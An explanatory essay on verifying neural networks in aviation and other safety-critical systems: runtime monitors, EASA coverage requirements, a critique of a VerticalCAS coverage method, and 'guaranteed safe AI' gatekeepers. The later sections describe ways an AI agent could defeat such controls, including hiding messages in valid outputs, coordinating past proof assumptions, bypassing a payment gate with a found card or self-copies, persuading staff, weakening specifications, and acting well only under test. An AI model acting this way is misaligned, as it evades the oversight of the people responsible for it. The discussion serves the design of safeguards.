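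A monitor that catches half of a network's errors would have difficulty meeting this definition of coverage at any operating point. Yatbaz and colleagues evaluate their monitor as a low-overhead supervisory signal and don't present it as a safety mechanism on its own. The recovery function must use only trusted data, so if a monitor rejects the camera's output during a landing, the aircraft needs another way to determine its position.

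### What happens after the alarm

The box monitor for runway images rejects 8% of correct answers. At ten images per second, that is a false alarm about every 1.2 seconds. Limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 hours would require a rate of about 3 in 100 million images. Even that could be too high for a car that makes an emergency stop each time, because the car behind may not stop in time. Suppose the monitor prevents one crash per million hours and causes 1,000 unnecessary stops in the same period. If more than one in 1,000 of those stops leads to an equally serious crash, the monitor makes the car less safe. Slowing down instead of stopping would reduce this risk, but it would need its own proof of safety.

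Many fallbacks are also much less capable than the network, which engineers usually choose because nothing simpler can do the job. If the vancomycin device responded to an alarm by giving no dose, the concentration would stay below its limit but the infection would go untreated. A safety net is an exception because its fallback is the table itself, which always gives the required answer. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends letting a learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety argument hold. If those assumptions fail often, the fallback runs much of the time and largely determines the system's performance.

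For systems that can't stop, Hobbs and colleagues suggest safe loiter circles for fixed-wing aircraft and safe orbits for spacecraft. Their example is a spacecraft that must keep its distance from another without running out of fuel. On a suitable natural orbit, it can stay safe indefinitely with its engines off. An aircraft burns fuel while it circles, so loitering only gives the crew time to find another way to land. If fog covers every airport within range and the camera is the only landing aid on board, the aircraft will eventually have to land using the network that the monitor rejected.

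## Measuring how much of the operating domain is covered

Runtime monitors handle unverified inputs one at a time, once a system is in service. A regulator has to decide before then, and so needs to know how much of the operating domain the evidence covers. Coverage can be measured in several ways, and the results can differ widely for the same network.

### What EASA asks of a learned component

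The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) needs new rules for neural networks because engineers develop these networks from data, while existing standards such as DO-178 assume that engineers develop software from requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) traces the older standards' shortcomings to this difference. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) sets objectives for learned components and suggests ways to meet them.

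One objective is completeness, meaning the test data must cover the whole operating domain. EASA suggests dividing the domain into boxes along its operating parameters and counting the data points in each box. It lets the applicant choose the size of the boxes and says the assessment usually takes several methods and a lot of expert judgement.

EASA also wants evidence of stability throughout the domain, including its edges and corners. A stable network's output doesn't change unduly when the input fluctuates, for example because of sensor noise. Of EASA's requirements, this is the closest to a certificate. For the related objective of robustness in adverse conditions, EASA calls formal methods promising but "limited to local evaluations". The proofs for Boeing's image classifier are local in this sense, since they cover tiny regions around single photographs, but proofs for networks with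 a few inputs can cover a whole domain, as Julian and Kochenderfer had already shown in 2019 by filling one with verified cells.

The third requirement is a bound on generalisation, meaning how much worse the network may perform in operation than in development. The guidance gives a classical formula. With N training examples, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, below

√((d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N),

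where d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. Suppose d is 100,000, N is one million and δ is 0.05. The bound is then 0.55, so a network with no errors in training could still be wrong on 55% of new inputs. Getting the bound down to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large to be useful, and points to bounds from a separate test set instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million independent test examples give a gap of about 0.0012 at the same confidence, whatever the size of the network. But like the conformal bounds on perception errors, it limits only the average.

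None of these requirements is binding yet. EASA has based its rulemaking on the 2024 guidance, according to the agency's terms of reference. Its first proposal, from November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (EASA, 2026). In September 2026, Matt Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal, and that a second would adapt the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA has also published a new draft of the guidance, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no human present.

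### Counting the boxes that contain a test

EASA tried out a completeness check in ForMuLA, a 2023 study with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace on formal methods for learned components. The check divides the operating domain into subspaces and tests whether each contains enough examples. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, call it the closest existing approach to what EASA wants. They object that the study demonstrated the check on only two categorical variables, mission pattern and operating environment, judged the result by looking at a plot, and didn't specify how fine the subspaces should be.

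It also relied on sampling, including Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads samples evenly along each variable but doesn't cover every combination of values. If two variables are each divided into 100 segments, 100 samples put one in every segment of both variables but reach only 100 of the 10,000 combinations.

Stefani and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, propose to require a test in every combination and to make this affordable by first removing combinations that don't matter. They demonstrate the method on VerticalCAS, which advises aircraft to climb or descend:

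| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Ownship's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |

The full grid has 55,296,000 combinations. Reducing two of the variables to a single bin each leaves 192,000. Applying two more rules, based on the aircraft's motion, leaves 76,416.

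Stefani and colleagues then checked 1.97 million states recorded in their earlier simulations against this grid. The states fell into 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, but only 2,001 of those were among the 76,416 that count toward coverage, for a coverage of 2.62%. More than two thirds of the combinations reached were ones the method excludes as unimportant. The low figure is unsurprising, because nobody had designed the simulations for coverage. The list of empty combinations is useful because engineers can turn it into new test scenarios.

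For the network's performance, EASA's guidance also includes a much weaker standard, which is coverage of all *pairs* of operating parameters. The five variables in the table have 19,280 pairs of bins, and each test covers ten of them. At least 6,000 tests are needed, because each test covers only one of the 6,000 pairings of 100 altitudes with 60 times, but a good test plan might not need many more. Whether two aircraft collide depends on altitude, vertical rate and time together, so a plan that covers every pair can still miss the dangerous combination.

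### Whether the reduction drops dangerous cases

Stefani and colleagues say that their reduction is conservative and discards no safety-relevant combination. That claim doesn't hold up for VerticalCAS.

The clearest problem is the previous advisory, which they reduce to one bin because it keeps successive advisories consistent and doesn't describe where the aircraft are. But in Julian and Kochenderfer's design, the previous advisory determines which of nine networks runs, so a combination can count as covered even if eight of the networks have never run there. This matters because when Teuber and colleagues checked a similar set of networks, they proved two safe and found counterexamples in six others. Restoring all nine advisories gives 687,744 combinations to cover. The existing tests cover between 0.29% and 2.62% of them, depending on how many advisories occurred in each combination originally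 counted as covered.

Fixing the intruder's vertical rate is easier to defend, because the intruder always flies level in these scenarios. But it shrinks the domain, so even full coverage would provide no evidence about intruders that climb or descend, even though the stated operating domain includes them.

The remaining two rules are supposed to remove only harmless states. One removes intruders too far above or below to reach the ownship's altitude in time. An ownship that climbs or descends at 3,200 feet per minute covers 53.3 feet per second, and a near collision means a vertical distance under 100 feet, so with τ seconds left the method keeps altitudes up to

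min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

At ten seconds, the limit is 633 feet. This limit is sound for a collision at the moment of closest approach, but it doesn't account for an intruder that stays alongside afterwards, a case the VerticalCAS proof had to cover.

The other rule removes every state in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, such as when the ownship is below the intruder and descending, which is about half of all combinations. But the test is meant to check the network's advice, and bad advice can turn a diverging encounter into a collision. Suppose the ownship is 200 feet below a level intruder and descending at 300 feet per minute, ten seconds before closest approach. If it keeps descending at that rate, it will pass 250 feet below. If the network wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the pilot accelerates at 12.2 feet per second squared, the ownship gains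 213 feet and arrives 13 feet above the intruder.

The ACAS Xu network failed in this way in the horizontal plane when, during a tail chase, it turned a diverging ownship back into the intruder's path. A coverage method with a similar rule would have excluded that situation from the engineers' search.

These problems can be fixed by keeping the nine advisories in the grid and applying the rule for diverging aircraft only where no advisory can bring them together in time. The number of combinations would rise, perhaps to over a million, but a simulator could still run that many.

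### What one test in a box is worth

A bin counts as covered once one test falls inside it. Each VerticalCAS bin spans 30 feet, 200 feet per minute and one second, and the network's advice can change within it. If the advice is wrong in a tenth of a bin, a single random test has a 90% chance of missing the fault. Detecting such a fault with 95% probability takes 29 random tests per bin, or about 2.2 million for all 76,416 bins.

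Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety. They cite a model from software testing in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault disturbs the program's internal state, and the disturbance reaches the output. Covering a bin meets only the first of these conditions.

A certificate for the bin would rule out every violation of the property inside it. For VerticalCAS, such certificates take little computation, since Julian and Kochenderfer's verifier handled more than eight times as many cells in less than six hours of processor time. Counting tests makes more sense for systems that no verifier can handle, and VerticalCAS is presented as a small demonstration of a method meant for larger domains, where it hasn't yet been shown to work.

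If the aircraft's software rounds every input to the centre of its bin, as in Jia and Rinard's method, one test at each centre is as good as a proof of an open-loop property.

### Volume means little for images

With few inputs, the share of the domain's volume that has certificates is a reasonable first measure of coverage. With images, it is close to meaningless. Take a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and suppose a verifier proves that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 0.1. Unless a pixel is near black or white, its permitted range has a width of 0.2. The certified region then fills

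0.2⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁵⁴⁸

of the space of all images. Certifying a million such regions raises the exponent to −542. Yet by the standards of image verification a radius of 0.1 is generous, and a million regions of that size might include a large share of the digits that people actually write.

Volume can also overstate coverage. If we pick each pixel's value at random, the average brightness of the image is almost always close to 0.5. More than 99.999% of the volume consists of images whose average is between 0.45 and 0.55, and nearly all of them look like television static. Handwritten digits on a black background are much darker, so a proof for every image between 0.45 and 0.55 would cover almost the whole space but hardly any digits.

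Other geometric measures have their own problems. Stefani and colleagues mention the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the data points. It can include large areas with no data, such as the empty middle of a ring of points. Another measure adds up the volumes of spheres drawn around each data point. The result depends on the radius and can exceed 100%.

EASA defines its boxes by operating parameters instead of pixel volume. A box might be "200 to 300 feet above the runway, at dusk, in light rain". A single photograph is enough for that box to count as covered, though the box contains an enormous number of different images. EASA warns that parameters such as altitude, time of day or image brightness may not describe images in enough detail, because nobody can list every possible background.

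### A domain in human terms

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues set out to characterise operating domains rigorously for aviation in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023). But even a precise description may use the wrong categories. Philippa Ryan and John McDermid argue in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024) that people describe a domain by weather, road layout and traffic, while the network receives arrays of numbers. The conditions that are difficult for the network may not be the ones that are difficult for a driver, such as fog or rain. Engineers who plan their tests around the human description may therefore miss real hazards and gain false confidence.

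One of their examples is an object detector that labelled a picture painted on the side of a building as a bus. Another is the fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. An automated test car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. A test plan with separate categories for pedestrians and bicycles could have been complete without including a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

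ACAS Xu has the same problem even though it has only a few inputs, as the jump in the intruder's direction directly behind the ownship showed. Stefani and colleagues concede the general point and note that nearby inputs can have very different representations inside the network.

Ryan and McDermid would start with the human description, then examine the trained network to find where it actually works. Engineers would use the gaps to design safeguards, and would retrain only if a gap is dangerous and no safeguard can deal with it more effectively. Retraining can move the gaps, so the analysis may have to start again. Ryan and McDermid aren't sure how feasible this is.

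Preimage methods are one way to examine a network, and they work for small networks. For image networks, somebody would have to translate the resulting conditions into terms that a pilot or regulator can use, because an airline can obey a rule against landing in fog but not one about pixels or internal units. So a human description of the operating domain is still needed to decide when to use the system, even if it doesn't reliably show where the network fails.

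Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, analyse a network's layers mathematically and divide the possible images into classes according to how the network processes them. They then use statistical tests over these classes to estimate the remaining error probability, with an upper confidence limit. They argue that nobody can justify a claim that tests have covered the network without considering its internal structure. They apply the method to obstacle detection for driverless freight trains and hope to transfer it to automatic taxiing, take-off and landing.

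### Weighting cells by how often they occur

Completeness requires data in every box, however rare. EASA also asks that the data be representative, meaning that it follows the distribution of inputs in operation. An unweighted data set with plenty of examples from every rare box is not representative. Engineers can meet both goals by collecting data for each box and then weighting the boxes by how often they occur in operation.

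The weights come from an *operational profile*, which gives the probability that an input in service falls in each cell. Write pᵢ for that probability and λᵢ for the probability that the network fails on an input from cell i. The probability of failure on a random input is then

p₁λ₁ + p₂λ₂ + … + pₙλₙ.

λᵢ is zero if a certificate shows that the network is correct everywhere in cell i. Without any evidence about the cell, the only safe value is 1.

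Suppose certificates cover cells that receive 99.9% of inputs. The remaining 0.1% could all be failures, so the best claim available is at most one failure per thousand inputs. Better proofs for the certified cells can't improve this figure. Testing the uncertified cells can. If n random inputs from those cells produce no failure, the failure rate there is below about 3/n with 95% confidence:

| Failure-free tests in the uncertified cells | Bound on failures per input | Tests needed for the same bound without certificates |
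|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion |

Certificates cut the amount of testing by a factor of 1,000 in the last two rows, which is a strong practical argument for partial verification. Effort is best spent on common cells, because a common cell without a certificate weakens the claim far more than a rare one.

The calculation depends on an accurate profile. If the uncertified cells receive 1% of inputs instead of 0.1%, every bound in the table is ten times too optimistic. The frequency of rare conditions is the hardest to estimate, and these are probably also the conditions where verification fails. The tests must also follow the real distribution of inputs within the uncertified cells. λᵢ is zero only if the certified label is correct throughout the cell.

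Aviation's targets are far stricter than any of these figures. For large airliners, the usual target is at most about one crash-causing failure per billion *flight hours*. A system that decides once per second makes 3,600 decisions per hour, so a bound of one failure per thousand decisions allows 3.6 bad decisions per hour. If each bad decision caused a crash, meeting the target would take around 11 billion failure-free tests in the uncertified cells. Most bad advisories are harmless, because there is no other aircraft nearby or the next advisory corrects them. But the sum over cells doesn't show how often they are harmless, which requires a closed-loop analysis.

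Redundancy is the other way to reach such numbers. Peleska and colleagues calculate that low-speed freight trains could achieve a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour with cameras alone, using three subsystems with two channels each. The train proceeds only if all three subsystems agree, and otherwise falls back to a safe state. The calculation treats the channels as independent. If three detectors each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their errors are independent, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion. If 1% of each detector's misses have a cause that makes all three miss, such as low sun or an object missing from all three training sets, the rate rises to about one in 100,000.

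## Whether the method extends to general-purpose AI systems

Most networks that researchers have verified do a single job, such as choosing a turn or a dose. A large language model produces text on almost any subject in response to a *prompt*, the text it receives. It becomes an *agent* when it is connected to software that lets it send email, run programs or spend money. All four premises behind the car's guarantee are harder to establish for these systems.

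### The four premises for a language model

Size is the most obvious obstacle to a component proof. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a very small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can handle. Luo and Liu's network for finding keypoints on an airplane is large for a verified network, with about 657,000 parameters. A language model with 3 billion parameters has more than 4,000 times as many.

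A faster verifier would still need a property to prove. The car's contract was an inequality on two sensor readings. Nobody has a similar inequality for separating harmful medical advice from harmless advice, because the same sentence can help one patient and harm another.

Coverage fails because the operating domain is too large to divide into cells. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and real prompts are often much longer. By comparison, HorizontalCAS needed 74.1 million cells. Grouping similar prompts doesn't work as it did for distances and angles, because adding "not" to an instruction can reverse the correct response. Weighting prompts by how often they occur doesn't help much either. If certificates covered 99.9% of ordinary prompts, an attacker could still choose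 every prompt from the other 0.1%.

The system proof needs a model of whatever the agent's actions affect, and fidelity requires that model to match reality. Four equations described the car in the cross-wind, but for an agent that sends email, the model would have to include the people who read its emails and what they might do next.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the strongest case for trying anyway. They want powerful AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee, produced by three components:

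- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects
- a *verifier*, which proves that the AI or its output meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

In Daggitt and colleagues' scheme, W was the world model and Φ the specification. The important difference is that the verifier can examine each output instead of the network. A *gatekeeper* then lets an output take effect only if there is a valid proof that it is safe. The AI can be any size, and nobody has to understand how it works. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, people may find it easier to write and inspect a model of a domain than to understand the AI that acts in it.

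Some researchers consider testing inadequate for general-purpose AI systems because attackers search for the inputs that testers missed, and because an AI might behave well only when it detects a test.

The specification can limit the probability of harm instead of requiring it to be zero, as Martinez Suñe notes in reply to a critic. The world model can also be imprecise. Nora Ammann explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting its exact value. The VerticalCAS proof did something similar by allowing the pilot any acceleration within a range. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in general this way. The world model would include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to prove the system safe for all of them.

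They also give a simple formula for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps is really safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, this is only 37%. Getting to 99% requires an ε of about 1 in 100,000.

### People in the world model

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the model matches the world. Ammann and Dalrymple's group both answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage. An engineer could use the car's budget, for example, to work out at once what happens if the sensor error doubles. But an explicit assumption can still be wrong, and assumptions about people are especially hard to get right.

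Suppose an agent answers customers' emails, and the specification is that no message leads to anyone being harmed. If the model of the recipients lets them react in any way, any message could lead to harm, so the only agent that passes is one that sends nothing. If the model excludes some reactions, the proof doesn't cover people who react in those ways. VerticalCAS had a similar trade-off, since its proof held at δ = 5 and failed at δ = 6. Engineers can measure how pilots accelerate, but nobody has comparable limits on how people respond to arbitrary text.

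Ammann largely accepts this. The 2025 article describes the approach as unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, but better suited to electricity grids, supply chains and other areas with solid science. Hatfield-Dodds replied that advocates talk about closed domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, and about powerful general AI when they argue that it is important. That criticism is fair to the 2024 paper, whose examples include household robots that never harm anyone and an AI that stabilises the climate, but less fair to Ammann, who argues that many narrow applications could together protect the infrastructure that criminals or a rogue AI would attack.

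The debate about DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the specification. Critics argued that nobody can prove a virus harmless without simulating a whole human body. Ammann replies that it is enough to show that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, although this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The test wouldn't rule out all harm either, because a DNA sequence can also encode a toxin. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, proposes a simpler specification. A biosafety board approves a list of sequences, and a gatekeeper stops the synthesis machine from making anything else. The board judges which sequences are safe, so the proof only has to cover the gatekeeper's check against the list.

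### Assumptions that the system itself can break

The formula with ε assumes that an AI encounters errors in the model only by chance, but an AI that searches for the best plan can be much more likely to act on them. Suppose the model is wrong about one plan in 100,000. An AI that considers a million plans will come across about ten of these, and if the errors make them look better than the rest, it will choose one. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same problem for specifications as Goodhart's law. A measure of harm that works in ordinary situations can fail once a capable system optimises against it.

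An AI can change the conditions a proof assumes. Suppose a proof analyses several agents separately, on the assumption that they can't communicate. If the agents find a way to exchange messages, the proof no longer applies.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the AI during operation and switching to a backup if observations contradict the world model. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. The second claim goes too far, because every guarantee about a physical system is conditional. A wind gauge, for example, would make the car's proof more useful. But the monitor has to detect the problem in time to switch, using data that the AI can't influence.

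Outputs that pass the gatekeeper can also contain hidden messages. If 1,024 delivery schedules meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can encode 10 bits. A year of daily schedules could carry 3,650 bits, enough for about 450 characters of text. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique, so the AI can only give that answer or decline. This could work for finding the cheapest schedule, if a fixed rule breaks ties, but many tasks have no single right answer.

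### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to demonstrate gatekeepers in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through them.

ARIA has since changed the plan considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised AI for this work because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The agency later dropped a second funding round for physical applications and moved its demonstrations to cybersecurity. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that AI progress had falsified the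 hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The programme's revised thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

Ammann now directs the programme, which runs until the end of 2027. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is also building open-source tools that let many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs.

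Software is a sensible place to start, because a program's behaviour can be defined much more precisely than a person's. An earlier US defence programme, HACMS, showed that verified software components could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a piloted helicopter. But secure software only limits what an intruder can do, and doesn't ensure that an agent with legitimate access uses that access well. Hatfield-Dodds had asked to see a demonstration project, and the current programme's first demonstrations will now provide little evidence about whether a gatekeeper can control a powerful AI in the physical world.

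### Treating the large model as untrusted

*Foundation models* are large general-purpose models, including language models, that developers adapt to many tasks. For vehicles, drones and robots that use them, the October 2026 agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes leaving the foundation model unverified and proving properties of the smaller components around it, where engineers can define what counts as correct.

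The foundation model can propose any action, but a Simplex architecture controls whether the machine carries it out. The software can switch to a verified controller, or block or modify a single unsafe action.

An explicit record of objects, positions and relationships sits between the foundation model and the controller, and ordinary software can check it. Each component that reads or writes this record has a contract, which must include units, coordinate systems and uncertainty, because a careless conversion can invalidate the proofs on both sides. For example, a drone's perception software might report an obstacle 12 metres away, give or take 3 metres, when a safe landing requires 10 metres of clear space. If the conversion drops the margin of error, the planner will approve the landing even though the obstacle may be 9 metres away.

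The agenda recommends checking outputs one at a time for tasks such as translating code. The foundation model writes a translation, and an independent tool tries to prove that it behaves like the original. If the proof fails, the tool returns a counterexample and the foundation model tries again. A wrong translation can't pass if the tool is sound, so nobody has to trust the foundation model. The method works less well for turning a written rule into a formal specification, because a specification can be consistent and still misstate the rule.

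Contracts also make systems easier to update. If a new foundation model meets the same contracts as the old one, engineers may not have to verify the rest of the system again. But for perception, the evidence that a model meets its contract is still mostly statistical, as it was for taxiing and landing. According to the agenda, such contracts are not guarantees in themselves.

Some recent work aims to extend contracts and certificates to agents and larger systems. The theory projects listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* include one on certifying AI agents and another on protocols between autonomous programs. Ammann's thesis cites a 2026 paper by Capucci and Myers on combining Lyapunov functions through assume-guarantee reasoning. A language model can most easily satisfy a contract that requires nothing of it.

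### A payment agent with a verified limit

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers but has no direct access to the bank. It sends each request to a small program, the gate, which holds the bank credentials. Write x for the requested amount in pounds and S for the total that the gate has paid out so far that day. The gate makes the payment only if the supplier is on an approved list and

0 < x ≤ 500 and S + x ≤ 2,000.

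It then replaces S with S + x. At midnight, it resets S to zero.

The invariant is 0 ≤ S ≤ 2,000. It holds at midnight, a refused request doesn't change S, and an accepted request leaves S at no more than 2,000. This argument assumes nothing about the agent. In the notation of Daggitt and colleagues, the system is safe for every function f, so the specification ψ can be empty and the language model needs no certificate. The proof still holds if developers retrain the model or an attacker takes control of it. Coverage is also complete because the gate applies the same conditions to every request.

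The company therefore has a firm limit on its losses through the gate. If someone reviews the payments at the end of every week, the agent can misspend at most £14,000 between reviews.

Fidelity still matters even for such a simple program. In the proof, requests arrive one at a time. If S is 1,600 and the agent sends two requests for £400 at the same moment, the real software might check both before it updates S. Both would then pass, and the day's total would be £2,400. The real gate therefore has to check each request and update S in one indivisible step. The condition x > 0 is also necessary, because without it a request for −£2,000 could lower S and allow more payments.

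The gate must also be the agent's only way to spend money. If the agent finds a company card number in an old email, it can buy things without using the gate. If it can start a copy of itself with a separate gate and counter, the two can together spend twice the daily limit.

Even if the gate works as modelled, the guarantee covers only payment amounts and recipients. The agent can still pay the same invoice four times or pay for goods that never arrived. It can spend £2,000 just before midnight and another £2,000 just after. It can also cause harm without paying anyone, such as by signing a contract that commits the company to pay later or by sending customer data to a stranger. The limit can cause harm too, if the gate refuses an insurance payment and the company loses its cover.

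Engineers could require every payment an AI agent makes to match an order and a delivery record. This would prevent duplicate payments and payments for missing goods, as long as the records are accurate and the agent can't write them. But if warehouse staff confirm deliveries by replying to the agent's emails, the agent might persuade them to confirm one that never arrived. The guarantee against paying for missing goods would then depend on how people respond to text, which nobody knows how to model.

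### What cheaper proofs change

Machine-checked proofs used to require a lot of expert labour, but AI agents can now do much of this work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a proof that its agents wrote in Lean, an interactive theorem prover, using about six billion output tokens. The proof took 11 days and has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, according to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform.

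When proofs take less work to write, they can cover more realistic models. The vancomycin proof took about 1,200 lines and assumed one compartment and perfect measurements. AI agents could write the longer proof needed for several compartments and a sensor error. They could also revise proofs whenever engineers change a system's software. Ammann notes that the effort this takes has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system. But the proof would still rely on an assumption about how fast a patient's kidneys remove the drug, which someone has to measure.

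Someone also has to check that the agents have proved the right theorem. Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement its agents had proved matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, but no library contains the correct statement for a company's payments. Suppose AI agents write a new gate and prove that it approves a payment only if the amount, added to the day's *completed* payments, is at most £2,000. If the bank takes an hour to complete a payment, the payment agent can submit 20 requests for £500 in that hour. The gate approves them all because the completed total is still zero, and £10,000 leaves the account without violating the theorem.

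Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder for an AI to game than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. This is true when people have already fixed the statement to be proved. An AI that also writes the statement can choose a weaker one that is easier to prove.

Dalrymple and colleagues also hope that proofs will help companies and governments verify each other's systems even when they don't trust each other. Each side can check a proof for itself, but it also needs evidence that the proof is about the software running on the other side's computers. Ammann lists getting this evidence as an open problem.

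As AI takes over the proving, Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. Part of the programme therefore funds tools that find edge cases and hidden assumptions. Such a tool could reveal the problem with the payment gate by producing an example with 20 pending payments. Someone would still have to ask the bank how long it actually takes to complete a payment.
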